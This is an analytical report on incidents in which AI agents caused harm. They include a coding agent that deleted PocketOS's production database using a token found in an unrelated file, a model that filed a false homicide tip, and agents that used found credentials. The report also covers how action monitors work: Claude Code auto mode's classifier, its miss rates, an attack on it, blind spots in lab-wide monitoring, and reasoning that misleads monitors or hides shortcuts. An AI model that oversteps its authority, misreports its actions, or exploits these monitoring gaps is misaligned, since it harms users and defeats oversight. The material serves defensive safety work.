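Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. During a routine task in the staging environment, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but Railway's API required no confirmation, and a single request with the token deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

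When Crane asked the agent why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the events, but the agent wrote it afterwards, and it may not describe what caused the action. The agent's instructions already banned destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, though the agent described it as a worse case of the same thing. Crane concludes that written instructions of this kind are "advisory, not enforcing".

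Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The token had account scope, the broadest of four levels, which covers everything in a customer's account. In Railway's dashboard, a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours. The API operation the agent used had no such delay, and it also made the volume's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane had to restart the service from a three-month-old backup.

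Railway keeps a second set of backups offsite in case of disasters, and it recovered the database, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Railway then changed the API to delay all deletions by 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It also promised to clarify how much access each kind of token gives.

### Where the accounts differ

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation page didn't make the choice obvious.

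They also disagree about the backups. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so Crane assumed they were gone. Abdelwahab says they only appeared to be. Either way, Crane couldn't reach them himself before Railway stepped in.

Crane complained of more than 30 hours without an answer about recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration came 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. Both can be right, because Cooper counted from that contact. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) gives the outage as 30-plus hours, but that was only the time elapsed when Crane wrote his post. Crane announced the recovery later, on Sunday 26 April according to Leib and on 27 April according to Tom's Hardware.

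Accounts give different dates for the deletion. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April, so on 24 April. Leib's article puts it on the Saturday. A news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that date was a Saturday. Railway's account gives no date. Crane's date is the most likely, because he was there and his weekday and date agree.

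### One address for every operation

In the staging example, the agent's request used the method DELETE, which a decrypting proxy can recognise. Railway's API gives a proxy much less to work with because it uses GraphQL, a language in which the caller describes the operation in the body of the request. A GraphQL "query" reads data and a "mutation" changes it, but both can go to the same web address with the same method. Railway's *Public API* suggests a harmless query for testing a new token, which returns the account holder's name and email address. Next to the deletion at PocketOS, it looks like this:

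| Part of the request | Test query | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Host and path | Railway's GraphQL address | Railway's GraphQL address |
| Method | POST | POST |
| Access token | Account token | Account token |
| Body | Query for a name and an email address | Mutation that deletes a volume, with the volume's identifier |

A rule on host, method and path therefore has to allow both requests or refuse both. OpenShell's "read-write" preset, which blocks DELETE, would have allowed this deletion because it was sent as a POST. A read-only preset would have blocked the deletion, but also the test query and anything else the agent might want to look up.

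Logs of such traffic that contain only addresses and status codes also don't show whether a deletion took place. When Railway refuses a GraphQL request because the caller lacks permission, it still returns status code 200, which normally means success, and puts the refusal in the response body.

### What other controls would have seen

A gateway that read the request body would have found a mutation called volumeDelete and an identifier. It would have had to check for the mutation itself, because GraphQL lets the caller give the overall request any name. To tell production from staging, it would have had to look up the identifier in Railway's records. A ban on all volume deletions would avoid that lookup but would also block the deletions somebody wants. The agent also contacted Railway directly, with a token it had found on disk, so an effective ban would have required PocketOS to block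 every route to Railway that bypassed the gateway.

A narrower token would not necessarily have prevented the deletion. Railway's project tokens work in a single environment, so a token for staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane's token was for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, he would have needed a project token for production. Railway's documentation mentions no limit on the operations that such a token allows, so it might also have allowed the deletion. Crane asks for tokens that an owner can restrict by operation as well as by environment and resource, and the documentation supports his complaint about operations.

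A monitor with the task description would have had the most evidence for stopping the command. The task concerned staging, the token came from an unrelated file, and nobody had requested a deletion. Any of these was reason to stop the command, even without knowing that the volume was live. Whether a monitor acts on such clues depends on its accuracy. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation described guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production environments. His account doesn't establish why the guardrails didn't stop this command. If they were meant to cover it, Cursor had an enforcement bug, while Railway's token check worked as written.

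### A form that anyone can submit

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, also includes a case where Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. The report's best-known case did not require a token.

Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions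 prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

None of the remedies for PocketOS's token would have applied, because the site is open to the public and so has no caller's identity to check and no scope to narrow. A proxy could have blocked the site or all form submissions, but the test consisted of tasks on web pages, many of which involve a form. The tip's content would not have revealed the problem either, since a real witness who is afraid of the killer might also leave out a name. The tip was harmful because it was false, and the evidence for that was in the record of the test run, which showed that there was no witness.

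The model submitted the tip on 18 July. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October (8 October in Anthropic's report). The tip had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. The police didn't explain why, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

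EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when reviewers found them.

Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. But it thinks the model wrote the police tip as example content. Training a model to stop at obstacles would do little to prevent this kind of action, because the model hadn't met one.

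Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in its own tests. Those tests are weak evidence about new cases, since the developers knew what to look for. Turning off live access is more dependable, but evaluations can no longer show how a model behaves on real websites, and Anthropic has stopped running some public evaluations. Turning off access in evaluations also doesn't cover ordinary work inside the company. During a researcher's statistics project, for example, Claude Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment.

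### Other deletions, and attempts to count them

An agent can be wrong about whether its own action is reversible. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent on Replit, a coding platform, deleted a database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin against his orders. The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried anyway and got the data back. A control that relied on the agent's judgement of whether the deletion could be undone would have had the same wrong answer.

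The largest count of such incidents comes from Cyera, a data security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. They used a series of prompts to have Claude Opus 4.7 clean, filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an autonomous system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. They classify 65 cases as deletions or destroyed code.

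One of their examples is a 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. An internal coding agent troubleshooting a problem decided to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment, and a cost-analysis service was down for about 13 hours.

The figure of 188 is questionable. The study's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, 218 in total, and the article doesn't explain the overlap. It lists three runaway loops that each cost $47,000, which may all be the same incident. It also states that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane and Railway had both announced the recovery a month before the article appeared.

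*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that promotes Agent Guardian, a product Cyera launched that summer. Cyera therefore has a commercial interest too, since a company that sells protection gains from a broad definition of harm and a rising total. The total did rise sharply in December 2025, after only 27 cases in the first eleven months of that year. But companies were adopting coding agents quickly then, and nobody knows how many tasks those agents completed without trouble, so the count can't show whether the risk per task rose.

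Public records may also leave out most incidents. Halamish and Tokarev point out that companies often have no reason to disclose a failure, and may not even notice one. Invented records or faked test results can go unnoticed for months, while a missing database is obvious within minutes, so the list's 23 fabrications are probably a smaller share of the true total than its 65 deletions.

Adversa AI, which also sells AI security, found only nine publicly documented cases in fourteen months in which a coding agent destroyed data. In most of the nine, the model was trying to do something ordinary, such as clearing a cache, and the damage came from how the shell interpreted the command. A tilde, for example, can stand for a user's entire home folder. A monitor that checked only whether the plan was reasonable would have approved the plan, while a sandbox that kept the home folder read-only would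 have prevented the loss without needing to see it.

### Delays, reviews and separate backups

Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Like other ways of reducing the blast radius, it doesn't depend on recognising which deletions are harmful.

Delayed deletion works only if someone notices in time. PocketOS did, because its customers depended on the data every day. The colleague in the staging example might not. If the agent deletes the colleague's test database on Friday evening, the 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the colleague is back at work. The agent's token must also be unable to shorten the delay.

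The delay covers only the operation it is attached to. In docrocket-mad's thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had lost a whole set of tables to a single database command. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same kind of rescue. The accepted answer was that the volume was intact and that Railway couldn't reverse individual database commands. To undo those, a customer needs regular copies of the database or point-in-time recovery, which logs changes and replays them up to the moment before the mistake. Either one has to be set up beforehand. Other customers can't count on the help that PocketOS received. In persone950's thread, *Database Recovery*, Railway's support bot told a customer with no backups that the company doesn't recover data lost to "user-initiated actions".

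Staged changes let a person review an action before it happens. Railway's dashboard can collect proposed changes and show how they differ from the current set-up, then apply them only when someone deploys them. A person who expects a small repair in the staging environment has a good chance of noticing that the changes would delete a production database. This works only if the agent can't deploy the changes itself. Crane proposes that providers require confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message or an email, although an agent with access to the inbox could confirm by email itself.

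A backup is useful only if the credential that deletes the data can't delete the backup as well. Crane describes Railway's volume backups as a copy "in the same blast radius as the original". Even copies in other regions may not be enough. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted everything a $124 billion fund had stored in its cloud, including the copies in other regions. A backup with another company saved the fund. No agent was involved, but an agent with a powerful enough token could do the same to a smaller customer. On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the deletion at PocketOS, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline. A customer who kept every copy with Railway would probably have had trouble reaching any of them.

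### Limits on deletion and spending

Limits on the number of deletions do little when a single deletion can cause serious damage. Railway allows Pro customers 10,000 API requests an hour, and PocketOS lost its database to one request. A better limit depends on what would be lost. The provider could refuse to delete a volume while a running service is using it, or let an agent delete only volumes below a certain size. Such rules rely on the provider's records, so they work even if the agent is mistaken about which volume it has chosen.

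Spending is easier to cap because the loss builds up in small amounts. Halamish and Tokarev mention a coding agent that kept retrying a task and spent $4,200 in three hours. At that rate, a $100 limit would have stopped it after about four minutes.

### Messages, disclosed data and payments

Nobody can recall a message once someone has read it. A system could hold outgoing messages for an hour so that a person can cancel them, but this works only if someone checks them during that hour. Nobody at Anthropic found the police tip for 72 days. The company could tell the police that the tip was false, but the correction would have come too late if officers had already questioned someone because of it.

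Disclosed data is just as hard to take back. If an agent leaks an access key, the owner can cancel it and create another. But the loan estimate in the Cowork demonstration contained partial Social Security numbers, which people can't easily change, and no one can verify that an attacker has deleted every copy.

A bank can often reverse a card payment, but the return of a bank transfer may depend on the recipient's cooperation, and cryptocurrency transfers usually have no institution that could reverse them. Halamish and Tokarev cite a user's report that Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, when the user had only asked it to close one trading position. The money went to another of the user's wallets, so the user still had access to it. If it had gone to a stranger, only a cap set beforehand would have limited the loss.

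Recovering deleted data doesn't undo the disruption caused while it was missing. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

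## What a model-based action monitor observes

A colleague reading along with the PocketOS agent would probably have stopped it, because its task concerned the staging environment and nobody had asked for a deletion. Claude Code originally relied on its user to make this check. It could read files freely, but it had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. With a model-based action monitor, a second AI model makes the check instead.

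### The human reviewer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with about 93% in Anthropic's earlier figures. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve. Plans may be easier to judge because they explain in English what the agent means to do, whereas a prompt shows a single command. Users may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different design.

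The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, which should leave people more attention for the remaining ones. Many users also let the agent act without asking. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They watch for the agent going off course instead of checking each step, which works only if they notice in time.

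Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 commands that the monitor missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands shown early in a session to about 5% for those shown after 50 or more prompts.

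The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Developers may read more carefully when their own database is at risk, so 13.6% is probably too low for them. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes did not change during it.

### Inputs, verdicts and timing

A monitor receives a text record of the agent's work, which normally includes the user's request, the agent's earlier tool calls and the call it now proposes. Some monitors also receive the results of earlier calls and the agent's chain of thought, the text it produces while working out what to do. The monitor returns a verdict to allow the call, block it or escalate it to a person or a more thorough model.

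In the staging example, the record contains the request to "free some space in the staging environment", a command that lists volumes and a command that deletes one. The storage provider receives only the deletion. The monitor can compare the deletion with the request and see that the developer never named this volume. It can't tell whether a colleague needs the volume unless the record includes that information, so it is sensible to escalate the deletion to the developer, who can ask colleagues.

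In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The employee's permissions apparently allowed Claude to request that role, so an API-level rule had no basis for blocking the request. The monitor could compare the role with the employee's request for read-only access, and it blocked the call.

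A check before an action can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait and can't use the action's results. A later review of the logs can take longer and use everything that happened next, including how the people affected reacted. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. For example, a user's reply of "that was the live database" is excellent evidence for a reviewer, but it comes too late to protect the database.

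Reviewing a whole run can also reveal problems that no single step shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access and added monitoring of entire trajectories before restoring access for some users.

### How auto mode decides

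Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they run. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the mode sorts each action.

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with narrow permissions that the user has already granted. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that lets any Python script run, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the check.
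2. Claude may edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. Any harmful code in them is therefore left to code review.
3. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits elsewhere go to a classifier, which in the original version was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it would block, the same model rereads the record and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

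The classifier follows a template with more than twenty default rules listing actions to block, such as mass deletions, disabling logs, searching for usable credentials and skipping a review. It then checks for exceptions and for the user's authorisation. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one internal case, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the running job with the closest name. Auto mode blocks this because the job could be somebody else's. By the same reasoning, it should block the staging agent, which guessed which volume to delete.

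Anthropic withholds Claude's own messages from the classifier so that Claude's justifications, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

The classifier loses some useful evidence as a result. In the staging example, it would receive the delete command containing the volume's identifier but not the list the identifier came from, so it couldn't distinguish a copied identifier from an invented one. Anthropic tried restoring the withheld text, and the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's wishes. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives Claude's own account of events less influence. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly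 asked for.

Since the classifier never reads tool results, a separate probe scans them before they reach Claude and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. When Claude delegates work to a second agent, that agent receives Claude's instructions as if a user had written them, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions at the hand-off, while the original request is still available, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results return to Claude.

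After a block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

Some later changes give the classifier facts that it couldn't get from a command's text. It now receives the state of the repository before Claude runs a Git command that could discard unsaved changes. It also receives information about whether the destination is public or private before Claude uploads code, since a command that is routine for a private destination can leak code if the destination is public.

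### How much it catches

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its own staff, on real cases of "overeager" behaviour, and on synthetic attempts to leak data. An overeager agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
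| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but releases some harmful actions that the first stage had flagged. Together the stages miss 17% of the overeager actions, but with only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed. The classifier may miss a larger share of that harm.

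In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried different instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent benchmark, AmPermBench, built around this weakness. Its tasks specify what the user wants but not how far the agent may go. The benchmark's designers argue that the hard part is deciding whether somebody authorised a particular action, since many dangerous commands are easy to recognise.

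Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more context about the systems it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier hadn't just learned Apollo's examples.

Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, because the model it protected was easier to manipulate. Attempts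 against that model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

Testing this classifier on a fixed set of attacks also provides little evidence of how it would handle an attack designed specifically for it. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time.

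Results from ordinary use tentatively favour auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

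### Monitoring across a laboratory

AI companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use and the models they are training and testing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system. Probes read the model's internal activations, a reviewing model reads its work, and an investigative agent looks into suspicious cases. An automated investigation and a human response follow. This order makes sense because probes use little enough compute to run on nearly everything, while people don't have time to review that much. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

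*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the findings of *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review for the evaluation group METR. The review found that an estimated 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the strongest models was eligible for monitoring in July. Such gaps in coverage lower the overall catch rate, however accurate the monitor is. A monitor that catches 83% of the harmful actions it reads, but reads only 75% of them, catches 62% overall. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

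OpenAI deliberately switched off certain safeguards for the test described in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. It writes that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how a review can fail before any model judges an action. On 23 July 2026, the company began looking for cyber evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet by mistake. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic used an AI agent to search them quickly.

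That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cyber security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

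Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but doesn't show that the miss rate is low. If the search had an independent 20% chance of missing each incident, it would still find all four 41% of the time. The designers also had those four incidents as examples already. Because the initial scan looked for signs of internet access, it could have filtered out a run that caused harm only inside Anthropic's own network.

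Reading transcripts thoroughly at this scale would be extremely expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The evidence included about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so each transcript cost around $300. At that price, 9.2 million transcripts would cost nearly $3 billion. Most of Anthropic's transcripts were presumably much shorter, but Claude must also have examined each one far less closely.

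### A harmful instruction from the user

Auto mode's classifier compares an action with what the user asked for. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted in the attacker's prompt, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Such a comparison would not have shown a mismatch, because the attacker's instructions came in as the user's request.

That figure measures the agent's behaviour rather than a monitor's miss rate, but a monitor that relies on the same apparent intent has the same difficulty. Anthropic's engineers say that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. A more intelligent judge wouldn't have helped much, because it still wouldn't have known who wrote the prompt.

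A rule that applies even when the user consents can help. By August 2026, auto mode's classifier was designed never to approve certain actions, whatever the user said, including sending secrets to an outside destination. The classifier then has to decide whether the data is secret and whether the destination is outside the company. It can often tell both from the command and the settings, though encoding the data makes it harder to tell whether the data is secret. The rule also blocks a developer who has a good reason to send a key to a supplier, and who then has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A well-written phishing email could ask a developer to do the same.

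### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-looking action, so many monitors that review logs read it. To see what its monitors would have caught, Anthropic replayed the first three of its incidents through auto mode, which doesn't read the reasoning, and through a log-review monitor, which does.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result of the log review |
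|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | 7% | Flagged, because the model wrote about the harm |

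Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was working in a simulation, which led the log monitor to judge that no real harm was taking place. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. With the internal research model, the reasoning helped the monitor. That model's actions looked normal for a hacking exercise, and the monitor flagged them only where the model itself acknowledged the harm it had done. Removing the reasoning for every model would therefore fix the failure with Mythos 5 but make the monitor miss the research model's harmful actions. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whatever either version flags, but it would also get the false alarms of both.

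Auto mode's limit on repeated blocks would have taken effect at very different points in these cases. If blocks occurred at random, a classifier that blocks 66% of actions would reach three in a row after about 7 actions on average. One that blocks 7% would almost never block three in a row, and would reach its twentieth block after about 290 actions. The low rate may be partly due to Anthropic's instructions for auto mode, which tell the classifier to allow the intended activities of a hacking exercise.

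Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to escape a sandbox, and it reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Because it designed them with the incidents in mind, this result is weak evidence that they would catch other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security, which monitoring the models' reasoning would not correct.

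Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

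Some models can also control their reasoning when they have a motive to. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports on a test in which researchers told models to answer one question while reasoning about something else. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded. OpenAI acknowledges that this ability makes reading a model's written reasoning a less trustworthy way to check its alignment, and its safety researcher Tomek Korbak says the method has "no good substitute now".

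This also makes monitoring statistics harder to interpret. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and other tests in the overview support that reading. But flag counts can also fall because a model reveals less, and counts from a monitor that depends on written reasoning don't show which explanation is right.

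### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 83% of the harmful actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test, and flags an assumed 0.5% of the harmless ones. The expected numbers of alerts are:

true alerts = 10 × 0.83 = 8.3

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

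About 8 of the 508 alerts are true, or 1.6%. The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.3 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Catches every harmful action | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.05% | 8.3 | 50 | 14% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.0083% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 50% |

Catching every harmful action would barely raise the share of alerts that are true, because nearly all alerts come from harmless actions. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could flag only about one in 12,000 harmless actions. Anthropic's test of 10,000 harmless calls is too small to confirm a rate that low, because a monitor with that rate would raise less than one false alarm on average in the whole test.

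The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens after the alert. Auto mode blocks the action and lets Claude try another way, so 500 false alarms mean one harmless action in 200 needs a second attempt. If a person has to investigate each alert for five minutes, the 508 alerts take about 42 hours, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong in more than 98% of them. Claude Code's users were in roughly the same position when they began approving prompts out of habit.

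A second monitor can shorten the queue. If it dismisses 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, the person reads about 32 alerts, of which 7 or 8 are true, and finishes in under three hours. However, the combined system catches 75% of the harmful actions instead of 83%.

With the first monitor alone, about 2 of the 10 harmful actions raise no alert, so reading the alerts more carefully won't find them. The company could check a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed, but it would have to check about 29,000 to have an even chance of including at least one of the two.

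## Harmful code changes that look like ordinary work

Claude Code's auto mode leaves the agent's edits inside a project to code review. A code change does nothing until a computer runs it. The agent sends the change to a repository it has permission to use, and the code runs later on another machine, often with much wider permissions than the agent has. PocketOS lost its database within seconds of the agent's request, but a harmful line of code can have no effect for months, until someone uses the function that contains it.

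### One commit, from the agent to a customer

Suppose a company lets its customers view their invoices online. A developer asks an agent to tidy up the billing code and remove duplication. The agent's commit, a saved set of changes, touches 14 files and about 300 lines. Most of it renames variables and moves repeated database lookups into one shared function. One of the old lookups also checked that the invoice belonged to the customer requesting it, but the shared function doesn't. Once the new version is live, any customer who requests somebody else's invoice will get it.

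The agent uploads the commit to GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main version of the code. A colleague approves the request, and the existing tests pass because they only cover customers requesting their own invoices. A build server then turns the code into a finished program, and a deployment system installs it on the live servers, where it runs under a database account that can read every invoice.

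| Stage | What network policy observes | What permissions establish | What a monitor can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | A small transfer to github.com | The agent may write to this branch | The developer's request and every changed line |
| Review | A colleague's connection to github.com | Someone with the right to approve has approved | The changed lines, if the company uses an AI reviewer |
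| Build | Routine downloads and an upload of the program | The build server may publish | Usually nothing, because no agent is acting |
| Deployment | A download by the live servers | The deployment system may install new versions | Usually nothing |
| A customer opens another customer's invoice | An ordinary web request | The program may read every invoice | Nothing, because the agent finished long ago |

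Only a monitor or reviewer in the first two rows has the evidence to stop this change. That monitor or reviewer must find one missing condition among 300 changed lines, then confirm that nothing else in the program enforces it. In the last row, where the harm occurs, no control detects anything abnormal.

A harmful commit can also act during the build, before anyone releases it, although this example doesn't involve that. Build servers run scripts and tests from the repository, and they often hold credentials for publishing software.

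### Mistake, simplification or sabotage

The agent may have mistaken the ownership check for one of the duplicates it was supposed to remove. Or the developer may have asked for the removal because a gateway in front of the billing service now makes the same check. The removal could also be sabotage, for example by an attacker who planted an instruction in a bug report. The changed lines can be identical in all three cases.

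Innocent causes of insecure code are easy to find. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had security experts examine 120 failed attempts by coding agents to write secure code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's known vulnerable code from memory, and occasionally replaced a strict check with a lenient one as an "optimization". According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents can also write much less secure code when the existing code is insecure, so each vulnerability may serve as a template for others.

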